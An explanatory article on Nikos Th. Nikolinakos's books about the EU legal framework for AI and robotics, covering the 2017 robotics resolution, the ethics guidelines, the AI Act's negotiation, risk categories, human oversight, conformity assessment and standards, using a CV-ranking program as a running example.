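# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on the EU legal framework for AI and robotics

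## Nikolinakos, his two books and the EU policy they trace

Nikos Th. Nikolinakos is an Athens lawyer who specialises in technology, telecommunications and competition law and has written two long books on how the European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI). *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* (2023) traces EU policy from a 2017 parliamentary resolution on robots to the negotiations at the end of 2022 over the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* (2024) examines who has to pay compensation when an AI system causes harm and what the victim has to prove. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the first book had appeared, and the Commission later withdrew one of the two liability proposals examined in the second. Both books therefore describe law that was still being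 made, and readers today need to know which parts of it survived.

Nikolinakos came to AI from telecoms. He studied law in Athens and took a master's and a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. According to a biography from the Delphi Forum, a Greek conference organiser, he advised the national telecoms and postal regulator, EETT, on competition law and regulatory policy, and was general counsel of a major telecoms operator before he founded the firm Nikolinakos & Partners. His first book, in 2006, covered EU competition law in the converging telecoms, media and IT sectors. According to The Legal 500's directory profile, *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, he also helped draft the laws that put EU telecoms rules into effect in Greece and Cyprus. That experience may explain his interest in how a rule changes between the first proposal and the final vote.

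### The two books

According to the publisher's summary, Nikolinakos's 2023 book starts from the premise that AI needs a legal framework that promotes innovation and investment while addressing the risks of particular uses. The debate in Brussels was mostly about how to balance these aims, and he follows it in four parts. Part I covers 2017 to early 2019, when the EU institutions were still deciding whether AI needed its own law. Part II covers ethics, Part III the move in 2020 from voluntary guidance towards legislation, and Part IV the proposals of 2021. A single chapter on the draft AI Act takes up more than half of the 741-page book, from page 327 to the end.

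In that chapter he compares the Commission's text of April 2021 with the Council's successive compromise versions, up to its general approach (its agreed negotiating text) of 6 December 2022, and with the amendments that committees and political groups put forward in Parliament. He adds comments from companies, business and consumer associations, civil society groups and national authorities. The chapter is slow reading, but it is useful for understanding why a clause came out as it did, since a finished statute doesn't show the wording that was rejected.

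The drawback of this method is that the book stops while the negotiations were still under way. The table of contents gives some idea of the priorities at the time. Nikolinakos spends about 27 pages on police use of real-time biometric identification, meaning the live recognition of people in public places by their faces or other bodily features. He spends about four on general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its text, and general-purpose AI soon became one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations.

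The 2023 book covers liability among other topics, but his full treatment of it is the 2024 volume, which runs to more than 600 pages. Like the earlier book, it traces EU policy chronologically, here from the first policy papers of 2015 to 2018, through the assessments of 2018 to 2020, to the Commission's 2022 proposals for an AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive. For the Product Liability Directive, his comparison extends to the text that Parliament approved in March 2024. According to the publisher's summary, he argues that national rules requiring victims to prove fault suit AI badly, because the autonomy and opacity of AI systems make fault and causation hard to show.

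Independent reviews are hard to find. A web search brings up library catalogues and booksellers' pages, and the prediction that the 2023 volume will be a lasting work of reference comes from its publisher. Inga Ulnicane's *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2022) gives a chapter-length account of the EU's AI policy.

### Who makes EU law, and in what form

Three institutions take part in making an EU law. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one, as the Scientific Advice Mechanism explains in *Artificial intelligence*, its overview of EU policy in the field. The Council of the European Union is made up of ministers from the member states' governments, while citizens directly elect the members of the European Parliament. The Council and Parliament each amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. The three institutions do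 most of their bargaining in closed meetings, which is one reason a record of their opening positions is useful.

The European Parliament cannot propose a law, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may refuse but must explain why, as the law firm Dentons noted when Parliament made such a request in 2017. Several of the texts in Nikolinakos's history are requests of this kind. They are not legally binding, although they are drafted like legislation, with numbered articles.

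EU laws are mainly regulations or directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, with the same wording and no need for national legislation. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation by a deadline. The telecoms rules that Nikolinakos helped to bring into Greek and Cypriot law were largely directives. A company selling software in several countries faces one text under a regulation, but a separate national version in each country under a directive. The AI Act is a regulation. The two liability proposals of 2022 were for directives, since they had to fit into national systems of civil law that differ considerably.

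Lawyers also use the term soft law for guidelines, codes of conduct and similar texts that are not legally binding. These texts can still matter because legislators often adopt their vocabulary, as they did with the EU's ethics guidelines for AI between 2019 and 2021.

### From robots to trustworthy AI, 2017 to 2019

Nikolinakos begins his history with *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the resolution of 16 February 2017 in which the European Parliament asked the Commission for a directive. Parliament was mainly concerned about a gap in liability law. Existing rules worked when a court could trace the harm to a person, such as a manufacturer or an owner, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament doubted that they would work for robots that learn from experience and behave in ways nobody predicted. It thought product liability law did not fill the gap, because the injured person still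 had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

They asked the Commission to study a range of remedies. Owners or producers could be required to insure their robots, as drivers must insure their cars. A compensation fund could cover harm that insurance did not, and those who paid into it could have limited liability. A registration number could link each robot to its fund. The last remedy was a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated autonomous machines might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

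Lawyers already treat companies as persons, in the sense that a company can own assets and owe damages, and electronic personality would have applied the same device to a machine. The phrase is easy to misread as a call for robot rights. Electronic personality would help a victim only if the robot had money to pay damages, and a manufacturer might use it to protect its own assets from claims. Parliament was cautious. Members wrote in the same resolution that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In the annex setting out what the directive should contain, they asked for compulsory insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons. The Commission never proposed the idea.

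Other parts of the resolution lasted longer. Parliament wanted humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times, and advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording their actions and the logic behind them. It proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers based on four principles familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (acting in people's interests), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. It also asked for an EU register of advanced robots and suggested a European agency. These proposals concerned physical machines. The proposed definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded a credit-scoring program.

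In April 2018 the Commission widened the subject with a strategy for AI in general, robots included. The strategy aimed to raise technical capacity and the use of AI across the economy, prepare for social and economic change, and secure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission has since described the aim as making the EU a world-class hub for AI while ensuring that the technology is human-centric and trustworthy. In a Coordinated Plan that followed in December 2018, the Commission and the member states undertook to align their investment and national strategies, but neither document created duties for companies.

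For the ethical part, the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group issued a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019. Its framework has several layers, each more concrete than the one above.

The group began by defining trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with all applicable laws), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust (both technically and in its social setting). It left lawfulness largely to lawyers and concentrated on the other two components.

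The group followed its definition with four principles drawn from fundamental rights such as dignity, freedom and equality: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) reproduces this wording. Explicability means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a result. The first three principles correspond closely to Parliament's 2017 list. Explicability is new as a principle, and beneficence is no longer one, although some of its content reappears in a requirement about social and environmental well-being. The principles can conflict. The group's own example was predictive policing, which may prevent harm but also intrude on people's liberty. The group offered no formula for such cases and asked developers to reason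 about the trade-off and document it. Nikolinakos spends over forty pages on the four principles, more than on any other topic in the part on ethics.

The next layer turns the principles into seven requirements for actual systems.

| Requirement | What the expert group asked for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong |
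| Privacy and data governance | Developers respect privacy, look after the quality and integrity of data, and control access to it |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible whatever a person's disability, and involve relevant stakeholders throughout its life |
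| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is sustainable |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people have accessible redress |

The last part is an assessment list, a set of questions that a developer or user organisation can use to check itself against each requirement. The group opened a trial version to everyone from 26 June to 1 December 2019, gathered feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum, and published the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020. Completing the list is voluntary, and no authority sees the answers.

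### The turn to legislation in 2020

By then the European Commission had moved on to binding rules. On 19 February 2020 it published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before a formal proposal. Half of it covered research, skills and investment (the "ecosystem of excellence"), and the other half outlined a future law (the "ecosystem of trust").

AI covers everything from spam filters to surgical robots, so a law that imposed the same duties on all of it would either achieve little or be ruinous. The Commission therefore chose to reserve mandatory requirements for high-risk applications, which had to meet two conditions. First, the application had to operate in a sector where significant risks are typical, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create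 significant risks. According to Mondaq's summary, this depended on whether the use had legal or similarly significant effects on a person or company, whether it could cause death, injury or serious damage, and whether people could avoid its effects. The Commission wanted both conditions because risky sectors also contain low-risk uses, such as hospital appointment scheduling, where a software fault will not normally hurt anyone.

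An application that met the test would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before it reached the market. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* treats this assessment as a core element of the plan. The Commission suggested a voluntary label for all other applications.

The test was simple, but a list of sectors misses uses that are dangerous wherever they occur. Software that screens job applicants can shut someone out of work as easily in retail as in a hospital. The Commission recognised this and allowed for "exceptional instances" that would count as high-risk in any sector, naming recruitment and remote biometric identification. These were among the uses that worried people most, so the scheme relied heavily on its exceptions. In the draft AI Act of 2021, the Commission dropped the sector test as a separate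 requirement and listed risky products and uses directly.

In October 2020, before that draft appeared, Parliament adopted its own complete proposal for a regulation as a request to the Commission, based on the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). It adopted a separate request on liability at the same time. The Legal Affairs Committee, which wrote the report, called the expert group's guidelines a good starting point but said that such guidance "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". It argued that ethical principles were effective only where they were part of the law and somebody was responsible for checking compliance. The committee still accepted soft law for matters on which legislation would be premature.

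Three years earlier Parliament had asked for a directive on robots. It now wanted a regulation on "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies", a phrase that also appears in the title of Nikolinakos's book. The committee argued that without common rules, member states would each write their own. Most of the binding duties would apply to high-risk technologies. The headings in Nikolinakos's chapter on the draft include safety, transparency, non-discrimination, gender equality, environmental sustainability, a right to redress and a European certificate of ethical compliance. Each member state would name a supervisory authority.

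The Commission's proposal of April 2021 kept some of this, notably the focus on high-risk systems and the national authorities. It dropped the ethical certificate and left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes. Nikolinakos returns to that omission in his long chapter on the draft Act, where one heading pairs environmental and societal impacts with the principle of beneficence, which the expert group had left off its list.

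### Human oversight, from guideline to draft duty

The requirement of human oversight can be traced from ethics to legislation. In 2017 Parliament demanded human control over intelligent machines at all times. The expert group made this more precise. It derived oversight from the principle of respect for human autonomy, as a passage in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* shows, and distinguished three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and then monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. The group said that less oversight called for more testing and stricter governance, but it did not specify which arrangement suited which system.

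The Commission included human oversight among the mandatory requirements for high-risk applications in the White Paper, and gave examples of stricter and looser oversight. An official might have to confirm a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect. A bank might reject a credit card application automatically, provided that a human could review the decision afterwards, and a driverless car would need a stop button.

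Article 14 of the draft AI Act turned human oversight into a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems. The provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, had to design it so that people could oversee it effectively while it was in use. Those people had to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. For remote biometric identification, two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. A provider that failed to meet these requirements could not lawfully put the system on the EU market.

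Nikolinakos gives the subject more space as its legal weight grows, from about three pages on the guideline to eleven on the draft article. Article 14 as the Commission drafted it was mostly about design. A provider can build a stop button and write clear instructions, but it cannot make a tired caseworker press the button. Whether oversight works depends on whom the organisation using the system puts in charge, how much time they have, and whether they can overrule the machine without getting into trouble. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers, its term for professional users, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

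## The AI Act's risk categories and the disputes over them

To find out what the AI Act requires, a company has to determine whether its software is AI, whether the Act bans what the software does, whether it is high-risk, and whether the company must tell people that they are dealing with AI. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter illustrates how these questions apply.

### Sorting a program that ranks job applicants

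AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), which reproduces the adopted text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that learned from old hiring records which CVs tend to lead to an offer is therefore AI, but the Act does not cover a spreadsheet that sorts candidates by years of experience, because it follows a rule the recruiter typed in and infers nothing. The Act also covers foreign companies, such as a vendor in California, when the output is for use in the EU. It exempts military and national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and people's private use of AI.

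Next come the bans. In 2024 the EU prohibited eight practices, the last two and two others with exceptions:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or social situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting crime from a person's profile alone
- building face databases by indiscriminate scraping
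- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places

The AI Act does not ban ranking CVs, but it does ban inferring emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend that ban to recruitment. If a vendor's CV-ranking software also scored candidates' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews, that feature would be unlawful, however thoroughly the vendor tested and documented it.

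An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to check the product. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, based on a list in Annex III that covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes recruitment uses, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

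A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify for this exemption, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepare an assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The ranking program would not, because it profiles people (it processes personal data to evaluate them), and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

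The last question concerns transparency. A company whose chatbot talks to applicants must tell them that it is a machine, and the maker of a system that generates text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial. If the chatbot only answers questions about vacancies, the company has few other duties. Transparency duties can also overlap with those for high-risk systems. An employer using the ranking program must tell candidates that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Most other AI, such as spam filters, has no specific requirements, though companies have a general duty to promote AI literacy among their staff.

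### Four disputes

The three institutions disagreed about almost all of these boundaries. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Negotiators spent the first four rounds of talks, from June to October 2023, on less controversial parts of the proposal and on support for innovation, and reached a deal in December.

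| Dispute | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Software made with listed techniques, including statistical methods | Systems using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods | The OECD's definition, with no list of techniques | Close to Parliament's, plus the ability to infer |
| Live biometric identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with narrower exceptions and more safeguards |
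| Predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk, but crime analytics removed from the list | Ban on predictions based on profiling or personal traits | Ban only if profiling or personality traits are the sole basis |
| Uses on the high-risk list | Always high-risk | High-risk unless the output is "purely accessory" | High-risk only if the risk of harm is significant | High-risk unless the risk is not significant; profiling always high-risk |

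The Commission's proposed definition of AI listed techniques that included statistical and optimisation methods companies had used for decades without calling them AI. Ministers narrowed the definition to separate AI from "more classical software systems", in the words of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, commended the Council's work on the definition and on high-risk classification but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the law. Parliament instead adopted the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023). This brought the EU closer to its trading partners and avoided a list of methods that would soon be out of date. In August 2023, Hoffmeister's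 *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* still listed the definition among the open problems.

The final text of the AI Act defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer. This excludes a recruiter's spreadsheet. It is less clear whether the definition covers a simple scoring formula fitted to past hiring data, which the Commission's 2021 wording would clearly have covered.

**Live biometric identification.** The Commission wanted to let police scan crowds for victims of crime, imminent threats to life and suspects in serious cases. Governments wanted more room for their police forces, so the Council's version dropped the word "imminent", added threats to health and critical infrastructure, and covered more offences carrying a maximum sentence of at least five years. The EU's data protection authorities had called in June 2021 for a general ban on automated recognition of people in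 public places, and Parliament voted for a ban with no exceptions for the police.

Parliament did not get an absolute ban but obtained a much stricter procedure. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to respond to an imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, and to find suspects in offences that appear on a closed list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are already looking for, after assessing the effect on fundamental rights, and nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects based on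 the output alone. Police can do none of this unless their country has passed a law permitting it. Searching recorded footage later is classed as high-risk but is lawful, so a good deal of facial recognition falls outside the ban.

**Predictive policing.** The Commission and the Council classed software that estimates whether someone will offend as high-risk. In April 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed a ban, arguing that such predictions violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence and were likely to discriminate. The issue was still under negotiation when Nikolinakos was writing.

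Parliament voted for the ban in 2023, but the word "solely" later weakened it considerably. Police may not rate a person's risk of offending from profiling or personality traits alone, but they may use AI to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also excludes forecasts about places if they don't assess individuals, although using them to send patrols to the same few streets every night still affects the people who live there.

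The Commission's draft treated every system on its list as high-risk, however trivial the system's role. The Council worried about catching harmless software and exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, leaving the Commission to define the phrase later. The vendor of the ranking program could then have argued that its rankings were only advice and that the recruiter made the decision. Parliament instead counted a listed system as high-risk only if the risk was significant. A provider claiming that it was not would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. Civil society groups opposed any such exemption because companies would be deciding for themselves that the law didn't cover their products.

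Under the compromise, companies can exempt their own systems without waiting for permission, but they must document their reasons, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. The rule on profiling denies the exemption in the cases that had worried critics most. It also means the job-ranking program cannot be exempted, regardless of how independent its vendor thinks the recruiter is.

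### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

The provider of the ranking program must meet seven requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Several come directly from the 2019 ethics guidelines. The provider must then pass a conformity assessment.

Risk management continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, evaluates them, reduces them by design where possible and reviews the analysis when data arrive from actual use. The Council deleted the step on risks from foreseeable misuse, and the final text restored it. This matters for the job-ranking vendor because a customer may well choose managers with a tool built to select warehouse staff.

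Data governance covers the data used to train, tune and test the system. The provider has to account for where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, what they are supposed to measure, and what gaps they have. It must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. If a company mostly hired men for ten years, a program trained on its records will learn to associate successful candidates with being male. Deleting the column for sex won't fix this, because sports clubs and career breaks carry much of the same information.

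The Commission's proposal required data sets to be representative, "free of errors and complete", a standard that probably no large data set has met. The Council made the duties "more technically feasible", and the final Act requires data to be sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Nikolinakos gives data governance about fifteen pages, more than any of the other six requirements for high-risk systems.

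Checking for bias is legally difficult because a vendor can hardly test whether its program marks down disabled or ethnic minority candidates without knowing which candidates they are, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use it if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, provided that it strictly controls access, does not share the information with others, and deletes it once the bias is corrected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. An employer may now run its own check on the ranking program but does not have to.

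The provider builds some human oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. These measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A recruiter who receives 800 applications and reads the top twenty can use an override button to correct a mistake among those twenty, but she never sees the qualified candidate in place 412. For effective oversight, she would need time to read a sample of low-ranked applications and see which factors moved a candidate up or down. The employer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it finds a serious risk. Negotiators kept the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, but lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

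### Harm to the environment and to society

Nikolinakos devotes about eight pages to whether the high-risk category should include environmental and societal harm. The Commission's draft covered only harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, which mostly affect identifiable people. A system that wastes electricity or gradually lowers the quality of public debate may do more total damage, even if no one can show that it wronged them.

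Parliament took some account of such harm. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the texts side by side and shows that Parliament rewrote the statement of purpose to include democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Parliament also added two kinds of system to the high-risk list: those meant to influence elections and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. The final Act kept only the election systems. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, and providers must report serious environmental damage as an incident. But neither the exemption nor the risk management duty mentions the environment, so a provider can pass every high-risk test without considering it.

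There is a practical case for leaving environmental harm out of the risk categories. Providers assess one system for one purpose, but a model's energy consumption depends on its size and traffic, whatever its purpose. A reporting duty on the makers of large models suits that problem better, and the Act now requires them to document energy consumption. The case for leaving out societal harm is weaker, because a recommender system's reach is a property of that system, and its operator can measure it.

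### Parliament's vote and general-purpose AI

Nikolinakos used the draft amendments to show what position Parliament was likely to take, and he ends his chapter with about sixteen pages on how its members were preparing it. The method worked for the ban on predictive policing, which was already in the leading members' draft and survived. Pressure for a full ban on live biometric identification was also visible, since Parliament had called for one in a non-binding resolution of October 2021. Amendments are a poorer guide to subjects that nobody has yet taken seriously. Fessenko (2023), in *The Evolution of the Draft European Union AI Act*, found that the June vote "significantly" reshaped the Commission's proposal. The largest addition concerned foundation models, the big models on which companies build chatbots and other products, and the April 2022 draft had nothing comparable.

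Nikolinakos could analyse only the Council's version of the rules on general-purpose AI. It applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems because they might end up in high-risk products. The Commission would decide how the requirements applied in an implementing act within 18 months. A provider could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. Parliament thought the models needed their own duties from the start. France, Germany and Italy resisted this late in 2023, preferring codes of conduct, and the negotiators settled on two levels of duties.

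Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duties. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose risks could spread widely through the economy and society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Most of these duties apply before anyone knows what the model will be used for, whereas the Council's draft had tied them to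 a possible high-risk use.

An HR department that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants changes the chatbot's purpose. It therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all seven requirements. Many employers who paste CVs into a chatbot have probably never considered that they might count as providers. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

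### The dates now in force and the "nudification" ban

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment software from August 2026. The European Union postponed them a few weeks before that date because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Without standards, companies knew what they had to achieve but had no agreed way of showing that they had achieved it.

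| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| The eight bans of 2024; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
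| High-risk uses on the list, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt for longer than the table suggests. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model. A company with a ranking program therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

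The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect. It bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if ordinary users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such results and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and refusal training. The rule can therefore apply to general image generators as well as apps that advertise undressing people. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or edits that expose nothing new.

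Deployers break the rule only if they set out to make the material. The Act exempts purely personal use, so someone who makes such an image of a classmate at home is generally liable under criminal law, while the app's maker is liable under the AI Act.

### Are the categories too rigid?

Yadav (2025), in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, faults the Act for "rigid categorisations and asymmetric risk-assessment standards". The job-ranking program illustrates the complaint, because its vendor must meet the same seven requirements whether the customers are cafés hiring summer staff or hospitals hiring surgeons. A recommender system that shapes what millions of people read is not on the list. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but the legislature set most classifications in advance by naming areas of use, and nobody measures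 probability or severity before the duties apply.

Another objection is that the exemption lets a provider make the first judgement about whether its own product is dangerous. The provider also largely decides how much remaining risk is acceptable after it has taken precautions. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter on the law, describes a "legal turn" in which the EU stopped relying on industry to regulate itself through ethics codes. The exemption partly restores that self-regulation.

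Defenders of the list can answer that it is predictable. A small vendor can look up "recruitment" and see how the Act classifies its product, whereas a case-by-case calculation of risk would need expertise that the vendor lacks and would give different results in different countries. The provider can then make its precautions proportionate to the intended use. The Commission may also add or remove uses after weighing eleven criteria, including how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out and whether anyone can reverse the harm.

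This reply is fairly convincing against the objection that the Act covers too much. It is less convincing about dangers the list misses, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a new area or a new ban requires legislation. Nudification apps, for example, were widespread well before the EU amended the Act to prohibit them.

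## How the AI Act is checked and enforced

The EU regulates high-risk AI much as it regulates lifts and toys. The manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, puts the CE marking on it and sells it, and public authorities step in if something goes wrong. A program that ranks job applicants can therefore go on sale without anyone outside the company examining it. Malik and Solaiman (2025) point out in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* that the product safety model lets the AI Act build on existing institutions but risks inheriting their limitations.

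### From design to sale, and afterwards

The vendor starts its paperwork during design. It needs a quality management system that sets out written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and clearly divides responsibility among staff. It also compiles technical documentation on how the program works, what data trained it, how staff tested it and how accurate it is for particular groups of people. The vendor must keep this documentation for ten years after the program goes on the market.

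In the conformity assessment, the vendor checks the program, the documentation and its own procedures against the Act's requirements. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the result, and adds the CE marking, digitally if the product is only software. It then registers itself and the program in an EU database. A public authority that uses the program to hire staff must also register, but a private employer does not have to. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems.

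After the sale, the vendor collects data on how the program performs for its customers. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. Breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a vendor that discovers its program has been marking women down may have to report this even if nobody was physically hurt. A substantial change to the program requires a new assessment, unless the vendor planned and documented the change in the first one. This exception matters for software that continues to learn.

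### When an outside body has to check

A notified body is an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends mainly on what its system does.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including recruitment | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
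| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under product law |

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body when police or migration authorities will use a biometric system.

The Commission defended self-assessment in 2021 by arguing that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but much less with the risks AI poses to rights. This was a reasonable argument for the first few years, but it is less persuasive as a case for a permanent arrangement, because the vendor of the ranking program chooses which discrimination tests to run and then judges whether the program passed.

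### Standards, and what happens without them

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the system then has to show what is wrong with it. Standards are voluntary, so a vendor can use another method, but it then has to prove compliance without the presumption.

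Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, before the Act was final. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the committee missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next edition.

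The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference. The vendor of the ranking program can use the standard to show that its internal procedures are sound, but it gets no presumption that its training data are representative or its rankings accurate. The standards for those requirements were still under development in October 2026. For this vendor, EN 18286 therefore has a narrower effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in writing that it "changes everything".

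The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, but rejected it for use under the AI Act because its concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's.

If standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these create the same presumption. The 2021 draft allowed this whenever the Commission thought the existing standards insufficient. The final Act allows it only if the Commission has first asked the standards bodies and they have refused, missed the deadline, not followed the terms of the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance instead. Guidance would help vendors but would not create the presumption. Makers of biometric systems will also lose the option of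 assessing their own systems unless the relevant standards or specifications arrive before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

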